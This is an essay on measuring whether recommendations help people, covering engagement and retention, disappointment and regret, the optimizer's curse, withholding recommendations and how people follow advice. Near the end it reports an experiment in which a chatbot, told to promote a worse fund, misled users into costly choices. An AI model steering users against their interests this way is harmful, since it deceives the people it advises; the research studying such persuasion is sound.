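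This is plausible but untested. The data on individual engagement cover 961 events from 149 people, so the finding about replies rests on a few dozen cases. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the result when it describes users as more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. The paper found that likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, went mostly to posts that fitted people's values. A post that doesn't match someone's values can also be a good recommendation, since a person who cares most about helping others may still want to read about football in the evening. The study adds to the Twitter audit mainly by suggesting that the type of engagement matters, so the problem may lie partly in how X chose to weight each type.

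### The case for engagement

Platforms have a strong reason to rank by engagement, because people use ranked feeds more and keep doing so. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users nearly chronological feeds. Over three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

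Time spent is a form of engagement, so these figures alone don't show that users were better off. Retention is stronger evidence, because users have to decide to come back. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham (2023) estimates the long-run gain in daily users at 1% to 9%. He argues that platforms mainly want retention and use engagement to achieve it. However, the comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement, because the ranked feeds also included many other adjustments, such as penalties for low-quality content.

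The effects of those penalties support the idea that retention tracks something users value. Facebook removed many of them for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. YouTube also lost clicks at first when it began to optimise for watch time in 2012, but later gained retention.

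Cunningham compares this to shops selling apples only by how they looked, which would leave people with beautiful apples that had no taste. Engagement measures the immediate appeal of an item, which is good enough for a joke or a picture but not for a news story that may be false. People gradually learn that the feed disappoints them and use it less.

Platforms that demote sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship, often retain fewer users, according to Cunningham. He also says that platforms that surveyed users about this content were often disappointed to find that people felt fairly positive about it, and that people often rated misinformation as informative and worth their time. Clicks, return visits and stated preferences can therefore all favor such content, so objections to it have to rest on other grounds, such as harm to other people or to the user's understanding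 of the world.

The evidence is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. The Twitter audit also found that people didn't want more of the algorithm's political tweets. Question wording may explain some of the difference. Workshop participants reported that asking whether a post made the respondent angry gets quite different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Cunningham adds that platforms often try several wordings and keep the one whose answers best match their existing measures of quality. A survey chosen that way is not an independent check on what users want.

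### Does retention escape the problem?

In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so visits provide information that session length doesn't. Before the feed in the table became more tempting, a second user with better things to do (W = 1.4) gained 3 per visit. On the more tempting feed this user would lose 1.2 per visit, so they stop coming. Average session length among the remaining users rises from five items to eight, but there are fewer users. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the number of users and how often they visit, as well as session length.

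But the first user, with W = 1, keeps visiting although the benefit has fallen from 5 to 2. A visit shows that the person expects to gain something compared with the alternatives, but not how much. Retention falls only when a change pushes some people's expected gain below zero, so an operator whose users have poor alternatives could make its feed much worse before many of them left.

People may also return to a site without deliberating. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation out of their model, although they cite research suggesting it may play a major part in overuse. If using a site today makes people more likely to open it tomorrow, temptation can raise retention as well as session length. Links from friends can have a similar effect, because they bring people to a site before they have thought about whether to visit.

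A correlation between engagement and retention doesn't show why people come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compares long and short sessions on one platform, using nine cut-offs from 2 to 38 minutes. People came back sooner after longer sessions at every cut-off, and about 2.7 hours sooner at the 20-minute one. They may have come back because they had benefited, because they had formed a habit, or because keen users have longer sessions and visit more often anyway. The study does give a reason to distinguish types of engagement, since saving items and exploring a subject in depth predicted retention well, while high volumes of shallow browsing were often misleading.

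Short tests can also mislead. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality penalties looked like a success after one month and a failure after two years, so the usual test of one or two weeks would have missed the decline. Some measures of retention cover even less time. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey question developed at Meta about whether people would return for similar posts. The answers predict whether people come back the next day, but next-day returns would not reveal a disappointment that takes months to build up.

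There is also no good evidence that gains in retention make people's lives better. Cunningham and colleagues found that even large changes to ranking typically changed broad measures, such as wellbeing and political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to assess a major change to its ranking and found no difference in wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. These experiments show that a platform can change how much people use it without detectably changing their wellbeing. They don't prove that ranking is harmless, because they can miss effects on small groups or on society as a whole.

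Retention is still a better measure than clicks. Over a long enough period, it can reveal clickbait and other content that disappoints people once they know it better. It is much worse at revealing when people return out of habit, or when a feed is slightly better than nothing but could have been far better.

Engagement can also fall because a recommender has worked. If the maths teacher learns to choose techniques for herself, she will probably visit the site less, and her log will look the same as that of a teacher who gave up on the site. Another teacher may return every week even though her mastery lags.

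## How can disappointment be measured?

Suppose the teachers' site labels a module "4.5 stars for you". The maths teacher spends forty minutes on it and decides it was worth 3. The log records a long view, which looks like success. Two quantities describe what went wrong:

disappointment = expected value − experienced value

regret = value of the alternative she gave up − experienced value

Her disappointment is 1.5 stars. If she would otherwise have watched a module worth 4, her regret is 1. If the alternative was worth only 2, her regret is −1, and the recommendation left her disappointed but better off. She can also have regret without disappointment, as when she expected 3 stars, got 3 and never learned that she had passed over a module worth 4. She can report her disappointment, but calculating her regret requires an estimate of what a module she didn't try would have been worth to her.

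A bandit algorithm learns which items do well by showing them and recording the responses. In research on these algorithms, "regret" has a technical meaning, which is the total reward the algorithm loses by not showing the best item every time. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe this as the platform's loss rather than the user's. If the reward is a click, an algorithm that always shows the most clickable module has no regret, even if every teacher who opens that module wishes she had not opened it.

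### Rating an item twice

The most direct way to measure disappointment is to have people rate an item twice. They read the recommendation and rate how much they expect to like the item, then try it and rate it again. The first rating minus the second is the gap between expectation and experience. Bilgic and Mooney proposed this method for book recommendations in 2005, and Tintarev and Masthoff adopted it for films and cameras in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*.

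Both teams wanted to judge explanations, the short texts or charts that accompany a recommendation. An explanation can promote an item, which raises the first rating, or inform the person, which brings the first rating closer to the second. A site that counts only clicks or purchases can't tell these effects apart. Bilgic and Mooney found that a bar chart of mostly positive ratings tends to make people overestimate an item.

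Averaging the gaps can hide them. If one teacher overestimates a module by 2 points and another underestimates it by 2, the average gap is zero although both were badly informed. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore also average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs. This measures how far off people's expectations are, while the signed average shows whether a site oversells. In their earlier work, people considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, especially for expensive items.

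Their camera experiment illustrates why the measure is useful. The 47 participants rated cameras on a seven-point scale. Some read about the three features they had said mattered most to them, while others read about the price, brand and type of camera. Participants rated the personalised texts higher as explanations (3.27 against 2.38), but those texts informed them less well, with a larger average unsigned gap (1.88 points against 1.14).

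However, participants could decline to give a first rating if they had no opinion. They did so 17% of the time with the standard explanation and 2% with the personalised one. Without a first rating, there is no gap between ratings to measure, so the standard explanation may look better than it was. Participants also read Amazon reviews instead of using a camera, and the reviews were overwhelmingly positive, which may be why people in every group raised their ratings on average. Tintarev and Masthoff later ran a study in which people watched short films. Across their four studies, they concluded that personalising the explanations made them less effective, though it may have made people more satisfied.

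A small gap is not enough to show that a recommender is good. A site could eliminate disappointment by describing everything as mediocre, or by recommending only what people already know. Evaluators need to report the second rating as well as the gap.

### When the prediction changes the rating

The first rating may influence the second. People's judgements tend to shift towards a number they have seen, an effect called anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether a recommender's predictions have this effect at the time of consumption, in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* They ran three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes. Their later paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), describes the influence of online recommendations on ratings as significant and looks for ways to display predictions that reduce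 it. The team has also studied anchoring by other customers' average ratings, in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*.

Anchoring makes disappointment look smaller than it is. Suppose a displayed prediction pulls the later rating a quarter of the way towards itself. The teacher saw a prediction of 4.5 stars and would otherwise have rated the module 3, so she gives it about 3.4, and the measured gap is 1.1 stars instead of 1.5. The recommender also looks too accurate, and if it learns from her rating, it will overestimate her ratings of similar modules.

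One could hide the prediction from a random group of users and compare their ratings of the same items with those of other users. Another group could rate items only afterwards, in case people who rate an item twice adjust their second rating to match the first. Neither comparison would show whether a high prediction changes how much people enjoy an item or only what they report. If it does make a programme more enjoyable, some of the reduction in measured disappointment is real.

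### Why the top pick disappoints

People should expect some disappointment even from a recommender whose estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less value than estimated. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours items whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as items that are good.

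The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let p be the item picked and b the item that is truly best. Then

estimateₚ − valueₚ ≥ estimateₚ − value_b ≥ estimate_b − value_b.

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as p, and the second because p has the highest estimate. The last quantity averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and b doesn't depend on them. So the first quantity, the disappointment, must average zero or more.

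Suppose the site compares ten modules that are all worth exactly 3.5 stars to the teacher, and that its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.77 stars. The site therefore promises her about 4.27 stars and delivers 3.5, although no single estimate is biased. The overshoot grows with the number of items:

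| Items compared | Average overshoot, in standard deviations | In stars, if the error is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |

With 30 items it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The overshoot is largest when the items are equally good. It shrinks if some are clearly better than others, because the top estimate then more often belongs to an item that really is better. Smith and Winkler's original figures overstated this reduction, and they published a correction in 2007. For three items whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overshoot is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. Errors that the items share also reduce the overshoot, because they raise or lower all the estimates together without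 changing which item ranks first.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before choosing:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

This is the Bayesian posterior mean when both the true values and the errors are normally distributed. In the example, the true values don't vary, so w is 0, every adjusted estimate is 3.5, and the overshoot disappears.

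On a more realistic site, the modules differ in true value. Suppose these values average 3.5 stars with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as that of the errors, so w is one half. With ten modules, the highest raw estimate averages 4.59 stars, while the true value of the module with that estimate averages 4.04. Shrinking the estimate halfway to 3.5 also gives 4.04, so on average the teacher gets a module as good as the site predicted.

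She still gets the same module, because shrinking lowers the promised rating without changing the order when all the errors are equally large. The best of the ten modules is worth 4.27 stars on average, so she loses a little over 0.2 stars by not getting it. Shrinking can therefore remove her disappointment without removing this loss, or regret. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) calls this kind of shortfall decision loss. It is the difference between the total value of the items a company picks for a box and the total value of the items it would pick if it knew every true value. Choosing by adjusted estimates is the best the company can do with its data, so only better data can reduce the loss further.

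The order can change when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose module A has an estimate of 4.4 stars with an error of 1 star, because few teachers have rated it, while module B has an estimate of 4.2 with an error of 0.25. A's estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and B's gets 0.8. The adjusted estimates are then 3.68 for A and 4.06 for B, which puts B first.

Ben-Haim objects that someone has to know how true values and errors are distributed. This is a serious problem for a one-off business decision but a smaller one for a recommender, which has millions of past ratings. But those ratings come mostly from people who chose the items, so they may overstate how good an average item is. An operator can check its estimates by averaging the ratings people gave after trying the items it presented as 4.5 stars. If the average is 3.9, the operator should shrink its estimates more.

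Many feeds don't display a prediction. Users then form expectations from the title, the picture and the item's place at the top of the feed, so we can't calculate their disappointment from the site's estimates. The curse still applies to the operator's forecast of how much people will like its top picks.

### Time that people count as wasted

Most sites collect no second rating, and a person who loses interest halfway leaves a record that looks like engagement. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the Chinese company Alibaba, examines this problem. It uses "hesitation" for needing more time or information to decide whether an item is interesting, and "tolerance" for carrying on with something one doesn't really want and ending up uninterested.

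The first survey drew 6,644 responses, of which 5,556 were valid, and 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation. The second drew 3,864 responses, of which 2,879 were valid. In that survey, 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or as if they had wasted their time when they spent a long time on something and then found it didn't interest them. If this kept happening, 67% said they would think less of the recommendations and 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform.

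The first finding is unsurprising, and the last is about what people say they would do. Both surveys drew respondents from a website for software developers and used yes-or-no questions that described the unpleasant experience in some detail, which may have encouraged people to agree. The surveys are decent evidence that the experience is common, but they don't estimate how many clicks end this way, which an operator would need to know to correct its figures.

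Zou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in logs from Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao. On Taobao, they counted a click as tolerance if the person didn't then save the item, add it to the cart or buy it. People with more of these clicks in one week were more likely to click less in the next. But people who click unusually often in one week tend to click less in the next anyway, and they also make more of these clicks. On Kuaishou, they counted a view as tolerance if the person watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. By that definition, even someone who enjoys everything they watch will have many views counted as tolerance, because some of their views must fall below their own average.

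The team's live experiment is more informative. A Chinese video platform had been counting every click as a success. For some users, Zou and colleagues instead counted clicks followed by unusually short viewing as failures or weak successes. They ran four one-week comparisons, with 80,000 users in each experimental group. The share of users who came back the next day rose by an average of 0.15% to 0.67%, while time on the platform fell by more than 1% in three of the four comparisons.

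We would expect shorter visits and more returns if the change had removed some wasted time, as in the model of the impulsive and reflective selves. But the daily results ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so no single week's results are convincing. Next-day returns are also a weak test of satisfaction, and the experiment didn't ask people whether they felt less regret.

The paper also proposes measures of wasted effort. Time-to-disinterest is how long a person takes to reject an item or leave it. The hesitation tax is the extra time someone spends before deciding they aren't interested. A regret-adjusted click-through rate discounts clicks that lead to little viewing. For example, if 100 recommendations get 10 clicks, and 4 of those clicks lead to short views and count as a quarter each, the rate falls from 10% to 7%. This adjusted rate is closer to a measure of disappointment than of regret,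 because it doesn't involve comparison with an alternative.

### What negative signals miss

Operators can also look for signs of dissatisfaction in people's behavior, without a survey. The most common sign is leaving early, but it is ambiguous. The teacher may close a video after two minutes because it is bad, or because she has already learned how to run the quiz. Zou and colleagues recommend comparing her with her own habits, which accounts for how impatient she usually is but doesn't separate these two cases.

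A "not interested" button is clearer, since she has to choose to press it. Even then, she may mean that she dislikes the module, has already seen it or is busy today. In the surveys, 65% of respondents regarded pressing such a button as a way to show disinterest when shopping, but 70% said the same of swiping past. Actual use of the button is probably much lower, since MovieLens members ignored nearly all the requests to predict their ratings. Zou and colleagues suggest a one-tap option labelled "This is not what I expected", which would come close to asking about disappointment directly but would still record only the people who chose to tap it.

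Returned goods are stronger evidence because sending something back takes effort, but returns exist only in shopping, and people keep many things they regret buying. A survey some weeks later can capture regrets that take time to appear. By then the teacher may have forgotten what she expected, so the site needs to record her expectation at the start.

All of these signals miss people who leave without saying anything. Suppose a site disappoints 200 of its 1,000 users, and 100 of those 200 quit. A survey of the remaining 900 finds 100 disappointed people, or 11%, when the true figure was 20%. If the most disappointed users keep leaving, the survey results will improve even though the recommendations haven't. To avoid this, an operator can select people for the survey on the day they receive the recommendation, then email them later whether or not they come back. Some will not reply, and the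 operator should report how many, since those people are more likely to be unhappy.

### Withholding a recommendation

If a recommender can estimate regret beforehand, it can decline to recommend. Uğurel and Yabe propose this for outings, where a bad suggestion costs travel time that nobody can refund. They define the net value of an outing as its enjoyment minus the cost of getting there. One of their rules allows a recommendation only if the net value is likely enough to be zero or more. The other allows it only if

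expected value of (net value of the best available outing − net value of the recommended outing) ≤ a chosen tolerance.

If nothing passes, the recommender stays silent and people choose for themselves.

The researchers tested the rules in a simulated city with 250 artificial travellers. The recommender learned from feedback for 59 days, and they measured the results on the 60th. An ideal recommender that knew everyone's preferences gave an upper limit.

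| | Average net value | Outings with negative net value | Travellers worse off than without the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Withholds when expected regret is high | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Ideal recommender | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The regret rule cut the share of worse-off travellers by about a fifth and closed about half the gap in average value between the ordinary and the ideal recommender. It worked best with a lenient tolerance, set at the 95th percentile of expected regret. Stricter settings filtered out too many good outings and left travellers to choose worse ones themselves.

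The strict settings may have failed partly because of how the rule defines regret. Uğurel and Yabe describe regret as a comparison between the suggestion and what the person would have chosen alone, but the formula compares the suggestion with the best outing available, which the person might never have found. Suppose the best restaurant is worth 10 to someone, the recommender suggests one worth 7, and they would have gone to one worth 4 on their own. The formula gives a regret of 3, so a strict rule would withhold the suggestion even though it makes the person better off by 3.

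The artificial travellers also gave feedback after the outings they accepted, which real people mostly don't. Uğurel and Yabe used a simulation partly because withholding recommendations at random on a large scale raises ethical and commercial concerns. But Spotify already withholds a small share of its recommendations at random, so a test with real people seems feasible. Researchers would need to ask both groups how their evening went, because the logs would record only where the recommendation sent them.

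## Do people follow the advice, and is following it a good sign?

Following a recommendation takes more effort than clicking on it, so following it is usually better evidence that it mattered to the person. But this doesn't prove that the person benefited, because they may have been about to do the same thing anyway, or the advice may have been wrong.

### From a click to a habit

The table lists kinds of evidence that someone followed a recommendation, from weakest to strongest, using the maths teacher's module on short quizzes as the example.

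| Measure | In the teacher's case | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Click | She opens the module | She may only be curious |
| Stated intention | She says she will try the quiz | She may never get round to it |
| Self-reported action | Three weeks later, she says she tried it | She may misremember, or give the answer she thinks the site wants |
| Verified action | A colleague watches her run the quiz | She may never run another |
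| Action kept up | She still opens lessons with a quiz next term | She might have started without the site |

Intention ranks higher than clicks here because it concerns the module's purpose, even though it is only what people say they will do and not a record of what they did.

Many experiments measure only what people say they would do, because asking costs almost nothing. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports one such experiment, run by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began as a unit of the British government. The paper treats these stated intentions as a likely upper bound on what people actually do.

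General questions about trust are a poor substitute for measuring whether people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they took its advice, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following. Trust is an attitude, and people can follow advice without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option.

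### Partial following

People often go part of the way towards a piece of advice. When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, and then ask for a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the teacher expects 40% of her new class to pass a test on ratios. The site, which has records of similar classes, advises 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If the site had also advised 40%, the denominator would be zero, and we couldn't tell whether the advice influenced her.

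*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. A weight of about 0.5 is often sensible, because averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy, so most people give advice too little weight. However, participants were responding to a description of the adviser, and Bailey and colleagues warn that people may give too much weight to bad advice from a source that looks good.

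An average weight can also hide how individuals use advice. A mean of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it completely the other 30%. To separate these patterns, Love, Gronau and colleagues had 89 people repeatedly estimate the share of blue and orange in a moving display, each time with a machine's recommendation (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024). The most common pattern was a fairly steady compromise, but some people behaved differently. Evaluators should therefore report the spread of weights as well as the mean.

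The weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the advice, whether or not that makes their estimate more accurate. The teacher's weight is 0.5 however many of her students pass. If 55% pass, the advice cut her error from 15 points to 5, but if 42% pass, it raised her error from 2 points to 8.

### A trial with people's own problems

Estimating colours has few consequences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, tested advice on matters people cared about more. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*.

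In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model widely used at the time. A randomly chosen control group, about a ninth of the sample, chatted with the same model for the same time about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

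Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had. In the control group, 59.5% said the same.

The gap of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 75.6%. A majority of the control group also reported following their chatbot's advice, even though they talked with it about a hobby and didn't bring it a problem. Those reports may well be true, since the hobby chatbot also made suggestions. Some people in both groups may also have said yes out of politeness or because they remembered the conversation vaguely. Without a control group, 75.6% would look like strong evidence of influence, but the conclusions would be very different if the control figure were 20% than if it were 75%. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 10 to 22 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

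Even the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how much the advice changed what people did, because the groups reported on different advice. Someone whom the chatbot told to walk after dinner might have started walking anyway, and the researchers didn't ask the hobby group about walking. A stricter trial could prepare advice for everyone, show it to a random half, and later ask everyone whether they had done what the advice prepared for them recommended.

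The chatbot came in eight versions, which differed in how strongly the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the model had the person's details and questionnaire answers. Only access to this personal information had a detectable effect on whether people followed the advice, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the effect could be tiny. Luettgau and colleagues think it might be larger for commercial assistants that remember months of conversation.

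People did not follow advice noticeably less when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. This may be a reason for concern, but people had little bad advice to reject. After a second model screened the chatbot's messages for harmful advice, the researchers reviewed the results and judged that 0.09% of messages potentially contained any.

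### Why followers felt better

The researchers combined several questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09. At follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People whose chatbot had their personal details did slightly better at follow-up than people whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the control group.

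An evaluator who looked only at the people who received personal advice could have reached a much more favorable conclusion. At follow-up, well-being had improved by 0.11 more among people who said they had followed the advice than among those who hadn't. The followers also answered about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether the advice had made them feel better.

But followers in the hobby group also rated the advice about one point higher than non-followers did, and their well-being had improved by 0.17 more. If acting on advice about health, work or relationships had a special benefit, followers should have gained more in the group that received it. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to improve. Some people may give positive answers to every question. Or acting on almost any reasonable suggestion may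 help, including one about a hobby. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the researchers assigned people to conversations but couldn't assign them to follow the advice.

Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. Each had only one conversation, so the trial doesn't show the effects of consulting an assistant every day for a year. Career advice may take longer than three weeks to help. And since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Still, in this setting, people reported following the advice at a high rate without a detectable gain in well-being over those who chatted about hobbies.

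### Counting only what the advice caused

Researchers have come closer to measuring what recommendations cause in the case of clicks. Sharma and colleagues estimated that at least 75% of clicks on one type of Amazon recommendation would have happened anyway. They call these convenience clicks and the rest causal clicks. For e-books and toys, they counted more than 15 recommendation clicks per 100 page views but estimated that 5 or fewer were causal. Convenience clicks save the shopper a search, so the recommender deserves credit for the time saved, but not for the whole value of the item.

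A similar problem arises with uptake. If the teachers' site offers the quiz module to a random half of teachers, some of them will use quizzes whatever the site does, and many will ignore the offer. Suppose 30% of teachers who receive the offer use the quizzes, compared with 10% of the others, and their classes average one point more on a test. That one point is the effect of the offer, averaged over everyone. Only 20% of teachers changed what they did because of it, so if the offer works only through uptake,

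effect on those who changed = difference in outcome / difference in uptake = 1 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 5 points.

Economists call these people compliers. The table gives invented scores that fit the example.

| Teachers | Share | Class average without the offer | Class average with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use quizzes either way | 10% | 80 | 80 |
| Use quizzes only if offered the module (compliers) | 20% | 60 | 65 |
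| Don't use quizzes either way | 70% | 55 | 55 |
| Everyone | 100% | 58.5 | 59.5 |

Among the teachers who received the offer, classes average 70 if their teacher used quizzes and 55 if not. Comparing followers with non-followers suggests a benefit of 15 points, three times the true effect, because the teachers who would have used quizzes anyway have stronger classes to begin with. The same kind of difference could explain why followers felt better in both groups of the chatbot trial.

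Sharma and colleagues used the same calculation, the Wald estimator, on sudden jumps in Amazon's traffic, so their estimate strictly applies only to the people who took part in those jumps. Likewise, the 5-point gain applies only to compliers. The 70% who ignored the module might gain more from quizzes than the compliers did, or they might gain nothing.

The estimate depends heavily on the condition that the offer works only through uptake, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Suppose the site's email also reminds teachers to plan their lessons, and the reminder adds half a point to every class. Then only half a point of the offer's effect comes from the quizzes, and the effect on compliers is 0.5/0.20, or 2.5 points. The error grows as the difference in uptake shrinks. If the offer had raised uptake by only 2 percentage points, the half-point from the reminder would add 25 points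 to the estimate. The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from using quizzes.

The chatbot trial doesn't meet the first condition, because discussing a problem lowered people's well-being scores immediately, before they could have followed any advice. Dividing the difference in well-being by the 16-point gap would therefore be invalid.

### Right advice and wrong advice

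We have so far counted following advice as a success, which makes sense only if the advice is good. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that we can learn little from how often people follow advice alone. In its example, a person makes ten decisions, each with two options, and an AI system gives the right advice on seven. Suppose the teacher is that person, deciding whether each of ten pupils is ready to move on from fractions.

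| The teacher's behaviour | Right advice followed, of 7 | Wrong advice followed, of 3 | Total followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 7 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Spots most errors | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Rejects only right advice | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Follows everything | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

In the first three rows, she follows the advice 70% of the time, but her right decisions range from four to ten. Suppose she usually spots errors, as in the second row. The site then rewrites its advice in a more confident tone, and she starts following all of it. Uptake rises from 70% to 100%, but her right decisions fall from eight to seven.

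People can also make better decisions without getting better at judging advice. Suppose 70% of the advice is right and the teacher can't tell which. If she follows 70% of it at random, she will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If she follows all of it, she will be right 70% of the time, though no better at spotting errors. Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on explanations of AI advice. Adding explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, and the researchers found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People seem to have followed more advice in general, which improves decisions when most of the advice is right.

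*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows what can happen when much of the advice is wrong. In an experiment with small amounts of real money, people chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. Suppose someone pays in 100 units per period. Fund A takes 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, which leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 before any growth. Fund B takes 6 units and 3%, which leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2. Both grow at the same rate, so B pays more whatever the market does. For smaller payments, A can be the better fund.

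Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund. Others first consulted a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Of these people, 87% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, but only 34% did when it promoted the worse one. On average across the two cases, about 76% of people took the chatbot's recommendation, but only about 61% chose the better fund, which is no improvement on having no advice. People followed the advice at almost the same rate as in the AI Security Institute's trial.

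When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so the chatbot's errors were deliberate. Telling people that their bank provided the chatbot and might profit from their choice didn't detectably weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote one fund also swayed people, but less. Uptake was 66% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and 80% when human advisers promoted the better one. An operator that measured only uptake would rate the chatbot nearly as successful as the advisers, though the chatbot was costing its users money.

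To tell whether advice changed a decision, we also need to know what the person would have decided without it. If a teacher already thought a pupil was ready and the site gives the same advice, she will appear to follow it, though it may not have affected her decision. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice, and leave out cases where the advice matches their initial decision. They then calculate how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right reject wrong advice.

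A drawback is that people may stick to a first answer because they have already given it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real settings people see the advice before they have formed a view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that there is still little research on whether they are valid across domains. All of these measures also require a right answer, which a choice of fund can have but a choice of film usually doesn't.

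### When a chatbot improved choices

BIT's experiment avoided some of this difficulty by changing a detail that shouldn't affect people's decisions and measuring how much it did. In August 2025, BIT asked 3,793 adults in the UK and the US to make a series of imaginary decisions. One group had no AI. A second could click to consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to send it a message before answering. A fourth also had to send a message, but its chatbot encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

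In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offered a better room for free. Some read that they had paid the full $300, which they couldn't get back, and others read that they had paid only a $30 deposit. Without AI, the share who stayed with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid in full. In the group that had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the difference was 16 points. Neither the optional chatbot nor the reflective one reduced the difference significantly.

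In another scenario, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport, on which 11% of drivers arrive late, compared with 15% on the other. Some people read that the passenger missed the flight anyway. This bad luck increased the share who would take the less reliable route next time by 32 percentage points among people without AI, but by only 10 points among those required to use the chatbot.

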